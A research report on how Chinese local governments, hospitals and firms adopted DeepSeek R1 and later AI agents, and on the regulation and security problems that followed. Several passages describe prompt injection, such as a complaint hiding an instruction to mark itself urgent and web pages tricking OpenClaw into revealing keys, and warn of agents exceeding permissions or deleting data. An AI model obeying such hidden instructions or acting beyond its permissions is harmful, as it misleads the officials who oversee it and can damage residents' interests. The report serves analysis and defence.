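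However, Zhao's sources were mostly people who sell machines. They know what customers order but see little of what happens afterwards, and a salesman who no longer gets enquiries may be too pessimistic about the market. The period was also short. Zhao notes that many companies had set their 2025 technology budgets at the end of 2024, so a satisfied customer might have had no money for a second machine until the next year. Some leading makers still expected to sell thousands of machines with Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2025, up from perhaps only dozens in 2024.

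A chip shortage could also have reduced sales. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DeepSeek* relays a Reuters report that the rush to DeepSeek had raised demand for the H20 chip while American officials were considering limits on its export to China. A shortage would explain late deliveries and high prices, but it would not explain the fall in enquiries well, because people usually keep asking about a product that is hard to get.

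Ding repeated his view in 2026, in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*. He added that owners often couldn't update the software without new hardware, and that many companies gave up on the idea of owning a machine when they realised they lacked the skills to maintain one. These details come from Leiphone's review of its own 2025 articles, so they don't independently confirm the first investigation.

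### Did the buyers move to the cloud?

Customers may have stopped buying machines because they had started running the model elsewhere, either through an online service open to any customer or on a private cloud, where many departments share a set of servers reserved for them. If so, the drop in sales would not mean that use of the model had fallen.

Organisations processed 1,944 trillion tokens through models on public clouds in 2025, up from 114 trillion in 2024, according to IDC figures reported by Yanxia Lu, a research director at the market-research firm. But most of the customers were internet, consumer and device companies. Lu writes that traditional government and enterprise customers still chose private deployment first, because of data security and compliance.

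Spending on online model services grew by 421% to 1.29 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to IDC figures that Huanqiu reported in *IDC:大模型市场爆发* (2025). Spending on large-model "solutions", which suppliers build for individual customers, grew by 122% to 3.07 billion yuan. The main buyers were banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and state firms. They were still spending heavily on AI, though much of the growth may have come before the slump in April. IDC does not list all-in-one machines separately.

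Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said in March 2026 that China was processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day, according to an AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026). This national total is less helpful because it is not broken down by sector, and a boom in consumer chatbots could account for most of it.

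The evidence for private clouds is better. In a survey of 250 organisations in industries including government, finance and manufacturing, published by IDC and CAICT in 2026, more than 80% of provincial and city-level government bodies ran large models on a cloud reserved for government. Shenzhen and Suzhou had similarly offered DeepSeek in February 2025 through a city platform that many departments could use. A department with access to such a platform has little reason to buy its own server.

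The survey also suggests that buying a single machine was rarely the economical choice. Organisations tended to build their own systems once they needed more than 100 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Those that needed only tens of petaflops preferred a cloud service. A server with eight H20 chips provides a little over one petaflop, so a buyer who needed only one or two servers was far below the scale at which owning hardware usually makes sense.

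Some public bodies were buying AI as a service. In a tender for the city's 12345 complaints hotline, the Shanghai government sought large-model services and rented computing power. It wanted, among other things, a model to assist operators during calls and draft the resulting work orders. This is a single case, but the tender is much more specific than the Guangdong tender for a machine.

The survey shows where governments ran their models in 2026 but has no comparable figure for early 2025, and many of these bodies may never have owned an all-in-one machine. The evidence therefore doesn't prove that buyers moved away from these machines, but it does make falling sales a poor measure of how many offices had access to a model.

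Later evidence on usage partly supports Ding. The same survey found that governments and manufacturers used their AI hardware less than average, with fewer than 35% of them using at least 70% of their capacity. IDC blames projects that were "heavy on hardware, light on software", in which the owner installed servers without the programs needed to share them efficiently. A year earlier, Zhao had described buyers making the same mistake.

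Utilisation can be low even if every official uses the model constantly at work, because an office that works eight hours a day leaves its server idle for two thirds of the time. In another analysis, IDC argues that privately deployed AI in China has moved beyond the demonstration stage, but its sales figures cover image and speech software as well as language software, and much of this is unrelated to DeepSeek.

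The evidence therefore supports Ding's term "shallow" better than his term "narrow", at least if "narrow" refers to how many organisations had a model available. Neither the sellers nor IDC has published usage logs, which would show how deeply organisations used the models.

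## Official warnings and rules

China had few rules for language models inside offices and hospitals when the rush to install R1 began. Guidelines for government departments came out only on 10 October 2025, eight months after Longgang opened the model to its officials. A 2022 rule already banned AI from writing prescriptions in online care. Before the guidelines came out, expert groups offered hospitals voluntary advice, and security specialists warned that many private servers required no login. The central government was pressing for more use of AI over the same period.

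### A prescription ban older than R1

In February 2025 the health-insurance bureau of Hunan, a province in central China, barred AI from writing prescriptions. The notice, as summarised in *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2025), applies to hospitals and pharmacies in the public insurance scheme, including internet hospitals, which treat patients online. Every electronic prescription must come from a doctor certified under the scheme and go through a provincial platform that makes it traceable.

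Wang and Zhou point out that the notice matches an existing national ban. The ban is in the trial rules for online care that the National Health Commission (2022) and the agency for traditional Chinese medicine issued in February 2022, almost three years before R1. The notice looked like a response to DeepSeek because several Hunan hospitals had just installed it.

Suppose a patient in Hunan wants more blood-pressure tablets without going to a hospital. Under the 2022 rules and Hunan's notice, this should happen:

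1. The patient uploads records that contain a clear diagnosis. The doctor checks that this is a return visit, and sends the patient to a physical hospital if it is a first visit or the illness has changed.
2. The doctor, whose identity the system has verified, discusses the case with the patient or the family. AI software may not stand in for the doctor.
3. The doctor writes the prescription. AI may not generate it automatically.
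4. A pharmacist at the hospital checks the prescription, and a pharmacist at the shop checks it again.

The hospital must keep the patient's record for at least 15 years and the conversation for at least three. Provincial regulators can see the data, so they could later find out how a mistake happened.

The 2022 rules cover only online care, so they don't apply when a doctor on a ward asks R1 for a dose. Even online, a doctor probably complies by reading the model's suggestion and then writing the prescription personally. This matters because many hospitals installed DeepSeek partly to get such suggestions.

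The People's Hospital of Hunan Province connected DeepSeek to its office software on 16 February. Lu Xi, deputy director of its information centre, said staff often used it to get guidance on medication and interpret test results. He reported 1,237 users on an average day and 4.27 million requests by the end of February. That would be more than 250 requests per user per day, so software probably sent most of them automatically. The number of daily users is better evidence that staff were trying the system, though it comes from the hospital itself.

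Other authorities have repeated or extended the ban. Beijing drafted rules for online care in 2023 under which AI software "shall not replace the doctors", according to the South China Morning Post. In 2026 the national drug regulator published a guide for online pharmacies that also forbids AI from replacing the pharmacist's check, Huanqiu reported. Regulators have thus consistently applied this safeguard to prescriptions since before any hospital installed R1.

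### Private servers open to the internet

Many organisations chose private deployment to protect their data, but this works only if outsiders can't reach the server. The Chinese security company Qianxin (2025) claimed in the February issue of its magazine that 88.9% of privately deployed models were exposed on the internet, where anyone could use them without logging in.

That percentage is probably too high. Qianxin took it from a platform that maps internet-connected devices. Such a scan misses servers on closed networks, so the count likely leaves out the best-protected models. Qianxin also sells security products, so it benefits when customers are worried.

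On 1 March 2025 China's national vulnerability database listed a security weakness in Ollama, a free program for running models such as DeepSeek's on one's own machine. The entry is titled *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (CNVD, 2025) ("Ollama unauthorised-access vulnerability"). Ollama has no login by default, so anyone who can connect to it can use it.

This does little harm on a closed network. But if a hospital technician opens the server to the internet so that a doctor can use it from home, a stranger who finds the address can send requests, overload the server, change its settings or copy the model. Anyone can already download R1, but a version that the hospital trained on its own cases could reveal something about those patients. The document store usually runs in a separate program, so whether the stranger can read it depends on how well the technician protected that program.

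The database entry included no detailed fix. Owners can block outside traffic or put a login in front of Ollama, but organisations that bought a server because they lacked technical staff were the least likely to know they needed to do this.

Qianxin's March issue also carried a headline about the industry ministry's vulnerability platform warning of phishing attacks on organisations installing DeepSeek locally. *Risks of Unprotected AI Large Models* (OECD, 2025), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, covers Chinese press articles from the same month on unprotected models. It records plausible risks but no actual harm.

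The problem continued into 2026. In February LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported a scan that found 12,269 Ollama servers open to anyone. The United States had 1,829 of them and China 1,712, so the mistake is not particular to China. The count includes servers of every kind, so it doesn't show how many Chinese public bodies were exposed. In March, according to Zhao Yimeng's *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (2026), a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many owners of OpenClaw, an AI agent program, had also left it open to the internet.

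### Three checks before a hospital installs DeepSeek

On 29 March 2025 two expert groups published a consensus on installing DeepSeek in medical institutions. One group belongs to the Beijing Health Law Society and the other to China's society for biomedical engineering. According to Wang and Zhou, they want a hospital to assess three things first:

- **Clinical need.** The hospital should find out what problem each department has and fit the system to it.
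- **Data and equipment.** Raw patient records need professional cleaning, labelling and protection.
- **Law and ethics.** The hospital should review the legal and ethical risks and set up procedures that cover the whole process.

Under Wang and Zhou's steps, a hospital that wanted R1 to draft discharge summaries would first ask ward staff whether writing them was a problem. It would then check that its records were complete enough for the model to summarise, and decide what to tell patients. These steps are sensible, and the first might have prevented some purchases. However, as Wang and Zhou describe them, none tests how often the model's answers are right, and most leading hospitals had not published that evidence.

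The advice also came after hundreds of hospitals had installed DeepSeek. They could still carry out the assessments, but they had already bought the equipment and told the public about it, which made it harder to decide against the project.

The consensus is voluntary. Wang and Zhou class it as industry self-regulation, so a hospital would not break the law merely by skipping all three assessments. A patient's lawyer could still cite the consensus to show what a careful hospital does, though a court might not accept that argument.

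Older laws on medical devices, treatment and liability apply to DeepSeek as they do to other medical AI. But Wang and Zhou's table of Chinese regulations lists only two entries specific to DeepSeek's deployment, this consensus and the Hunan notice, which is mainly about pharmacies.

### The October guidelines and their thirteen uses

The guidelines of 10 October 2025 are much broader. They come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. According to the Carnegie Endowment, both agencies also headed the list of signatories to China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Carnegie describes the Cyberspace Administration as mainly concerned with controlling content and the NDRC as pressing for economic growth. The guidelines reflect both aims, as the agencies encourage departments to use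 large models but warn them not to do so carelessly.

The rules apply to government departments at every level, but not to hospitals or state firms. They recommend no particular model or supplier, as CSET notes, and never mention DeepSeek. They list thirteen uses in four areas. Local governments had already tried several of these uses with R1.

| Area | Uses in the guidelines | Example from early 2025 |
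|---|---|---|
| Public services | Answering questions; helping with forms; matching people and firms to policies | Beijing's adviser for company registration |
| Social governance | Inspecting buildings, roads and pipes; assisting law enforcement; predicting market risks | – |
| Office work | Drafting documents; finding information; assigning tasks | Futian's arbitration awards and complaint routing |
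| Decision-making | Warning of disasters; responding to emergencies; assessing policies; reviewing projects | Guiyang's emergency dispatch system |

R1 could do only part of this work. Inspecting a road, for example, requires a model that can read images from drones or cameras. The guidelines describe the thirteen scenarios as the main ones for reference, so a department could try others. The guidelines also list no forbidden uses.

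The model is supposed to have a "supportive" role in every use. Departments have to define its limits, warn users about them on the screen and label the text it produces. Where residents or businesses use the service, departments also have to review its content. The guidelines mention three ways to prevent hallucinations: human checks, software filters, and having several models check one another's answers.

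A department can choose among these checks according to the task and its technical abilities, so the guidelines don't require a person to approve every answer. Futian's rules are stricter and require an official to confirm whatever a digital employee produces. Comparing models can miss errors they share. If a benefit rule changed last month and every model searches the same outdated document store, they will probably agree on the wrong answer.

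The guidelines go further on testing than the hospital consensus does. Before launch, a department should test the model's output, the application, its settings and the data connected to it, and fix any faults. After launch, it should monitor accuracy and response times, collect users' feedback and use it to improve the system. If Futian did this with its complaint routing, it could learn which kinds of complaint the software misdirects most often and let staff handle those. The guidelines don't set a minimum accuracy or require departments to publish their results.

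### Sharing a model instead of buying one

The guidelines are meant to keep offices from each buying their own model. Provinces may run models centrally and offer them to the governments below them. Cities must follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use what the higher level provides and not build their own.

Longgang, like other city districts, is a county-level unit. It installed its own copy of R1 before Shenzhen offered the model to all its districts. Under the later October guidelines, Longgang should have waited for the city's shared model and built its writing assistant or complaints tool on that. The guidelines do not require existing systems to be shut down, so Longgang could probably have kept its copy.

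The two agencies argue for sharing systems, saying that separate ones waste money, create "model silos" and make security harder to manage. A province with one platform can employ specialists to protect it, whereas a small county may have nobody who knows that Ollama has no login.

Sharing a model could also help officials learn from mistakes. If a clerk in one district discovers that the model misreads a rule on injury compensation, the province can correct it for every district. With separate copies, the other districts would have to find the error themselves. But a bad update to a shared model could affect every office in the province at once, and an attacker would have to break into only one system. The guidelines require emergency plans, but they don't require a province to test an update in a few offices first.

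Another passage of the guidelines warns against "digital formalism", or using technology for show. It says departments should not blindly pursue technological leadership, build redundant systems, build without prior review, or force people to use a system. Some early buyers of all-in-one machines behaved in much this way. The guidelines also suggest that companies run the systems and charge governments by use, so that a department would pay little for a system its staff ignored.

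These recommendations came too late to explain the slump in sales of the machines, though they may have discouraged later purchases.

### Security and secrets

For security, a department has to verify who is using the system, control what each person can access, keep logs and audit them regularly. These duties address the open-server problem. The department also has to defend the model against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a resident could end a noise complaint with a sentence telling the model to mark it as an emergency. If the model followed that instruction, the complaint would be placed ahead of real emergencies.

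Qianxin cited security researchers who found that DeepSeek failed 86% of their injection tests. The magazine doesn't identify the DeepSeek model in that passage, so the figure may not apply to R1. A department would still have to run such tests on its own system, because the surrounding software can block some attacks or create new weaknesses.

Officials must also keep state secrets, internal "work secrets" and other sensitive information out of models not cleared to handle them. The guidelines recommend technical guardrails, which could include a filter that stops a clerk from pasting in a document marked secret. The national secrecy authority oversees models inside classified systems.

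The guidelines warn that combining data can reveal a secret even when no single document does. For example, a model that searches separate files on an important site's electricity use, staff rota and delivery times could show when the site has the fewest guards. Keeping the server inside the office doesn't solve this, because an employee may ask for information they aren't allowed to see. The search program therefore has to enforce each file's permissions.

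Employees can also bypass a private system. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned about relay services, which give users in China access to foreign models such as Claude and GPT through an intermediary. The ministry said the risks included leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). The article describes software developers as the growing group of customers, so it doesn't show that officials were using these services.

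### Can anyone enforce the guidelines?

The guidelines often use the word "shall", but their stated purpose is to provide a work orientation and "basic reference". They contain no penalties, deadlines or inspection procedure. Many recommendations also allow exceptions through wording such as "in principle", which appears in the passage on counties. A district that bought its own server in November 2025 would have gone against the advice, but nobody could have fined it under the guidelines alone.

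The guidelines may still influence officials. A finance office that wants to refuse a district's request for a server can now cite two powerful national agencies. For central bodies, the guidelines also place AI projects within national planning for government technology. This kind of enforcement depends on whether superiors care more about avoiding waste than about showing progress, and in Zhengzhou in February 2025 the city's party secretary clearly wanted progress.

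Some duties were already legally binding under China's laws on data, privacy and state secrets, which applied to R1. The country's rules on generative AI also applied where an office offered the model to the public. A department that leaked residents' files could therefore break the law even without the guidelines.

The Hunan notice is narrower than the October guidelines but easier to enforce. The prescription platform shows who issued each prescription, and pharmacies need the insurance bureau's approval to serve insured customers. The guidelines give agencies no similar way to see whether a clerk checked a draft.

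### Why filing rules missed the private copies

China already had a procedure for checking generative AI before release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, published in July 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A company offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion must assess the chatbot's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. The measures exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public.

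Shenzhen used R1 for both a public service and an internal government tool. Residents can ask the chatbot "Shen Xiao i" about benefits. Officials in Longgang use a private copy of R1, which residents can't log in to, to draft documents. The filing rules were written for public services, so officials could use the internal tool as soon as a technician had installed it.

The distinction makes sense if the main danger is that a chatbot will spread forbidden or false information to millions of people, since an internal tool reaches far fewer. But an internal tool's errors can still affect the public through the officials who use it. Hu, the injured worker in Futian, never used the software that drafted his compensation award, yet a wrong figure in the draft could have cost him money.

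Requiring offices to register with the Cyberspace Administration might not have prevented such errors. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agency built its registration system around controlling information. A model that refuses every politically sensitive question can still misread a wage slip. Catching that error requires testing the model on real arbitration cases, and the labour office is better able to design that test than an internet regulator.

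The October guidelines narrow the gap by recommending that, for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments use only models that have been tested in the market and filed with the regulator. For more dangerous specialised tasks, such as assisting law enforcement, departments may train their own models with expert help, and the passage on these tasks doesn't mention filing.

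The guidelines also don't specify whether approval of the original R1 under the filing rules would cover a version that an office had compressed or trained further.

### Targets for using more AI

While regulators warned against careless adoption, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more AI use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the take-up of new AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *China balances AI deployment, security in new public sector guidelines* (MLex, 2025) describes the October guidelines as part of this initiative. The guidelines were thus meant to make adoption more orderly rather than to stop it.

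The phrase "AI Plus" predates that plan, and the premier's March 2025 report to the legislature promised to continue the initiative. Qianxin wrote in February that installing a large model seemed to have become an important measure of whether an organisation was carrying out AI Plus. An office judged this way has more reason to install a model quickly than to delay for testing.

A later plan for industry has more detailed targets. Eight government bodies completed *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (MIIT, 2026) in December 2025, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) posted it on 7 January 2026. By 2027 they want:

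- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use across manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial AI agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in widespread use
- 1,000 companies that can serve as examples to others.

The plan also calls for stronger safety and security, but its headline goals include no numerical target for either. A local official can show progress by counting agents, even if factories rarely use them or the agents make costly mistakes. A target such as fewer equipment failures would be harder to measure, but an official could not meet it just by installing software.

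The Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC, which wrote the October guidelines, also signed this manufacturing plan. It promotes all-in-one machines, although the guidelines discourage small governments from building their own systems. The two policies can be consistent, because a factory may need a machine on site when its data is secret or a slow connection would stop production, while a county office that drafts letters can more easily use a model in the provincial capital. But an official could also read the plan as a sign that Beijing still wanted these machines to sell.

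The plan encourages central state-owned enterprises to go first and provide large-scale uses for AI. It also encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models. With a voucher, a small factory can try a model without buying a server and stop if it doesn't help. That is a cheaper way to learn than many of the purchases in early 2025, provided that officials don't judge success by how many vouchers they hand out.

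### Signs of compliance in 2026

The best evidence that governments followed the advice on sharing comes from Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek is based. According to Alibaba Cloud's sales slides from March 2026, *数字政府2.0* ("Digital government 2.0"), the province supplies the basic models, and cities and departments connect to them and adapt them to their own work, in principle without building duplicates. The province also runs a shared platform where one office can register a tool for others to reuse.

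This arrangement is almost exactly what the guidelines recommend. But Alibaba Cloud sells such platforms to governments, and its slides don't include the date Zhejiang adopted it. The province may have planned it before October 2025. The slides also don't show whether cities that already had their own servers stopped using them.

The same presentation gives examples of local systems, including one at the administrative service centre in Shanghai's Xuhui district, which installed a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model locally to help staff answer questions from businesses. The district may have installed it before the guidelines came out and kept it. If it installed the model later, it went against the advice on sharing, unless the model belonged to the city. The slides also repeat the guidelines' four areas of use as a list of possible applications. This gave a supplier a list it could use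 to sell systems, although the guidelines warned officials against redundant ones.

IDC and CAICT's 2026 survey found widespread use of government clouds, which also fits the guidelines' advice on sharing. The guidelines may not have caused this, because some cities had chosen shared platforms months earlier and falling budgets could have led others to do the same.

There is less evidence about the duties that matter most to residents, such as testing a system before launch and reviewing its answers. A province can point to its servers to show that it has a shared platform, but it would need records of how often officials correct the model's answers to show that they check them.

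## The second round: AI agents in Shenzhen offices in 2026

On 6 March 2026, a little over a year after its first digital employees, Futian released "AI Digital Employee 2.0". The new version is an AI agent, which carries out several steps on a computer by itself instead of only answering questions. According to Wei, it can split a task into parts, schedule them, run several at once and correct its own errors. The 2025 assistants drafted documents and sorted complaints, but an official had to start each stage of a task like an arbitration award.

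### What Futian installed

The launch coincided with a craze for OpenClaw, a free agent program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and can manage email and control a web browser. Chinese users call it the "lobster" after its logo. EyeShenzhen's *'AI Lobster' craze sparks innovation — and alarm* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 people took their laptops to Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for a free installation event.

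Press accounts link Futian's system to OpenClaw in different ways. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) describes the system as "equipped with" OpenClaw. Chen (2026), in *AI assists smart governance in Futian*, calls its core, DinTal Claw, a localised version of OpenClaw.

Both are probably wrong about the code. GenericAgent's project page, *Minimal self-evolving autonomous agent framework*, describes DinTal Claw as a government bot that runs on GenericAgent, and lists OpenClaw as a separate, much larger program. Futian's contractor, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, says it published the core code in mid-January and that the system has nine basic tools. This matches GenericAgent, which has seven tools for acting and two for memory. Its page dates the first public version to 11 January, though a later copy, GenericAgent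 (2026), gives 16 January.

GenericAgent works in a loop. A language model reads the state of the computer, chooses a step, carries it out with a tool, records the result and starts again. The tools let it read and change files, control a web browser, run code and ask a person for confirmation. It can run on various language models, but the launch reports don't name the one Futian uses.

### A licence application under each system

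At a service centre in the Hetao technology zone, the agent checks applications to change the hygiene licences that businesses such as hotels and hair salons need. It takes minutes to check documents that used to take staff up to a working day. The table compares the agent's work with what a 2025 assistant would probably have done, judging by how Futian's arbitration office prepared Hu's award.

| Step | With a 2025 assistant | With the 2026 agent |
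|---|---|---|
| Collect the seven documents | The clerk opens and uploads them | The agent downloads them |
| Check the details | The assistant extracts them and the clerk corrects them | The agent checks them |
| Write an opinion | The assistant drafts it when the clerk asks | The agent writes a report and recommends a conclusion |
| Decide | The clerk | The clerk |

If a hair salon has changed owners, the agent might retrieve the previous owner's identity card from an old application. Its report could still list seven valid documents and recommend approval. A clerk using the assistant could notice the wrong card when uploading it, correcting the details or making the decision, but a clerk using the agent could notice it only when making the decision, and only by opening the file. After reading a hundred correct reports, the clerk may no longer open the files.

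GenericAgent's tool for asking a person could restore one of the lost chances to catch errors, but the model normally chooses when to use it. Requiring the agent to pause while the clerk compares each document with the details taken from it would be safer and would still save the clerk most of the day.

Futian's other main example is harder to check. A researcher gives one command, and the agent sorts thousands of complaints about cosmetic clinics, looks for their causes, compares how other large cities handle them and recommends improvements. This used to take two weeks to a month. In March, Wei wrote that the agent did it "almost instantly", while the headline of Liu's June article put such research at one day. A researcher who hasn't read the complaints can't easily tell whether the agent sorted them correctly. Reading a random sample of 100 would help and might take an hour or two.

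In both examples the agent produces a report, and people decide what to do with it. But a recommendation can settle a decision if the person responsible approves it without checking it. Shenzhen's intermediate court and three research institutions warned in a May 2026 guide to agents in the courts, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, that agents could "hollow out" judges' core powers in this way. They wanted courts to use agents only as assistants.

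GenericAgent's memory creates another problem. When the agent solves a new kind of task, it saves the steps and reuses them. Xiao Yanghua, Aquaintelling's chief scientist, presents this as an advantage because the system adapts to new work without further development. But if the agent once accepts an expired certificate, it may save that mistake and repeat it for later applicants. Its behavior may also change after officials have tested it, so somebody has to review the saved steps as well as the reports.

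### The safeguards Futian claims

Xiao said the system runs inside the government's external network and uses its existing cloud security. Despite its name, the external network carries ordinary business between government offices and is separate from the public internet. The main weakness of the open Ollama servers was that strangers could reach them, and this separation makes it much harder for strangers to reach the agent.

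The closed network does less to stop prompt injection, because the files that residents send could contain hidden instructions. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites a researcher who calls the most dangerous combination in an agent a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Futian's licence agent handles both private data and untrusted content. The closed network should limit outside communication, unless the agent can also search the web, for example to compare Futian with other cities.

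Xiao also said that having only nine tools makes the system more secure and easier to control. GenericAgent is easier to inspect than OpenClaw because its core code is about 3,300 lines long, compared with 530,000. However, one of its tools can run any code, install other software and create new tools, so the number of tools is a poor guide to what the agent can do. Futian may have restricted that tool, but the launch reports don't mention any restriction.

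The district's 2024 guardian rules also apply. They cover software that works partly by itself, a description that fits the agent better than the 2025 assistants. A guardian can confirm a report before it takes effect, but if the agent overwrites a file while preparing the report, that change takes effect before the guardian sees anything.

Futian was more cautious about the rollout this time. In 2025 it gave accounts to 35 government units at once, but in 2026 it began with a trial at community service points. Officials said they would expand the trial as they confirmed that the system was reliable and complied with the rules, though they did not say how reliable it had to be.

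### Subsidies and warnings in the same week

On 7 March, the day after Futian's launch, neighbouring Longgang released ten draft measures to support OpenClaw. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) calls them the "Lobster 10". Most of the money would go to developers and service providers. Companies that contributed important code or built industrial applications could receive up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000). *Longgang releases draft plan to support OpenClaw development* (Han, 2026) reports that users would benefit indirectly, through subsidised "Lobster Service Zones" that install the program for free. A high-tech district in Wuxi, near Shanghai, proposed support of up to 5 million yuan.

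On the evening of 10 March, China's national computer emergency team issued an alert about OpenClaw's "extremely fragile" default security settings. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, reports that an attacker could put hidden instructions on a web page and trick the agent into revealing a user's system keys. The team also warned that, even without an attacker, the agent might misread a command and delete emails or important production data, according to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026).

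Some state bodies had apparently begun to restrict OpenClaw by then. Bloomberg reported on 11 March that government agencies and state firms, including the largest banks, had received notices in the preceding days warning them not to install the program on office devices. Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's network. Other notices required only prior approval, and several organisations had to report existing installations so that their superiors could check and perhaps remove them.

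Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026). The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, makes the restrictions sound more uniform than Bloomberg's account does. The Tom's Hardware article also reports more general advice from the industry ministry's vulnerability database to give the agent as few permissions as possible, avoid administrator accounts and keep its logs switched on. The central bank asked for "prudent" use of AI in finance but did not announce a ban on agents.

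On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security also warned that agents might exceed their permissions or ignore a user's instructions. On 22 March, the emergency team and a cybersecurity association published guidelines advising individuals to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers and run it on a separate device or in an isolated environment, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026).

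None of these reports mentions an order to stop Futian's system. If the system runs on GenericAgent, a notice that names only OpenClaw may not cover it, although both programs can run code and control a browser. A ban on one program also does little when staff can install a similar one.

On 8 May, the national internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry published opinions on agents in general. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control among the risks, and repeated the government's 2027 target for the adoption of agents.

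The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a draft guide to deploying and using agents on 31 March and the final version on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). The guide covers agents from the first assessment to removal, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. It applies to both organisations and individuals, but the law firm Morrison Foerster classes such guides as practical advice, not binding regulation. On 29 July the committee also issued drafts on AI browsers and on how agents interact, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026).

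### Comparing the two rounds

| | R1 in Futian | Agents in Futian |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 20 January 2025 | 11 or 16 January 2026 (GenericAgent) |
| District launch | 15 February 2025, 26 days later | 6 March 2026, 49 or 54 days later |
| Next dated national warning | 1 March 2025 (Ollama), 14 days after the launch | 10 March 2026 (OpenClaw), 4 days after the launch |
| National guidance on deployment | 10 October 2025, nearly eight months after the launch | 1 July 2026, nearly four months after the launch |

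Futian took about twice as long to go from release to office use in the second round as in the first. The district may have had longer still to prepare, because the contractor says it published the core code itself, so it presumably had the code before January. The longer gap is weak evidence that the district had become more careful, since connecting an agent to an office's systems also takes more work than connecting a chatbot.

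The official warning came sooner after the launch in 2026 than in 2025, but the emergency team was responding to OpenClaw's spread across the country, not to Futian. Counting from when the software first appeared reverses the order, since the Ollama warning came 40 days after R1's release and the March alert came at least 100 days after Steinberger created OpenClaw. EyeShenzhen also mentions an undated warning from the industry ministry that the risks of some OpenClaw installations were "extremely high". That warning may have come before Futian's launch, in which case the district went ahead despite it.

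Guidance on deployment came faster in the second round, but still too late for the launch. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told Bloomberg in March that adoption was outpacing even China's fast-moving regulators.

There is little sign that the October 2025 guidelines changed what Futian did. They may even have encouraged it, because in CSET's translation they tell departments to explore innovative uses such as agents. CAICT and Peking University highlighted this passage in *政务智能体发展研究报告*, a December 2025 report on government agents that described the technology as moving from trials towards large-scale use.

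Futian could launch an agent and still follow the guidelines' advice on sharing models by connecting the agent to a model that Shenzhen provides. It is unclear from the launch reports whether it did. Futian does keep the agent in the "supportive" role that the guidelines require, but its own rules had already required human confirmation a year earlier, and Xiao cited those local rules when he described the safeguards.

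### How far Futian's experience applies elsewhere

Futian is an unusual place to test how governments adapt. It had a government language model in 2023 and rules for AI assistants in 2024. Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026) describes Shenzhen, where Futian is a district, as a testbed with the country's first AI bureau. If Futian handles agents well, these earlier preparations may be the reason, rather than anything it learned from R1. A district that first used AI in the rush of 2025 might have no guardian rule and nobody able to inspect an agent's code.

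It is also unclear from Futian alone how many other districts followed. Xiao said that departments across the country were asking for his company's digital employees, but he has an interest in saying so, and enquiries don't always lead to installations. AIIA (2026), a guide by a Chinese AI industry alliance, reports trials of OpenClaw-type agents in government, finance and manufacturing, on isolated networks and with minimal permissions. This suggests that Futian's precautions were fairly common among official trials.

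The risk is probably greatest outside the official trials. The notices Bloomberg described also covered employees who had already put OpenClaw on their office computers, where there might be no guardian, contractor or isolated network. Futian's experience provides no evidence about how often that happened or what went wrong.

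## Does the speed undercut the case for early release?

OpenAI's argument for early release assumes that institutions get time to learn about an AI system before much depends on it. The first Chinese offices and hospitals had R1 running within about three weeks, while national guidelines for government offices took 263 days. This gap seems to weaken the argument, but how much depends on what people did with the model in the meantime.

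### The delays side by side

The table counts the days from R1's release on 20 January 2025 to the first working installation, because nobody recorded when staff began to use the model regularly.

| Adopters | First installation | First outside criticism | First binding rule | First guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local governments | Longgang, 8 February (day 19) | Thome, 28 March at the latest (day 67) | Futian's guardian rules, September 2024 (before release) | National guidelines, 10 October (day 263) |
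| Hospitals | Guangzhou, 10 February (day 21) | *JAMA* commentary, late April (about day 95) | Ban on AI prescriptions in online care, February 2022 (before release) | Voluntary expert consensus, 29 March (day 68) |
| State firms | Huaneng, 15 February at the latest (day 26) | Zhao's investigation, about July (roughly day 180) | None found | Regulator's meeting to promote AI, 19 February (day 30) |
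| Carmakers | Voyah's promised software update, 14 February (day 25) | None found | None found for voice assistants | None found |

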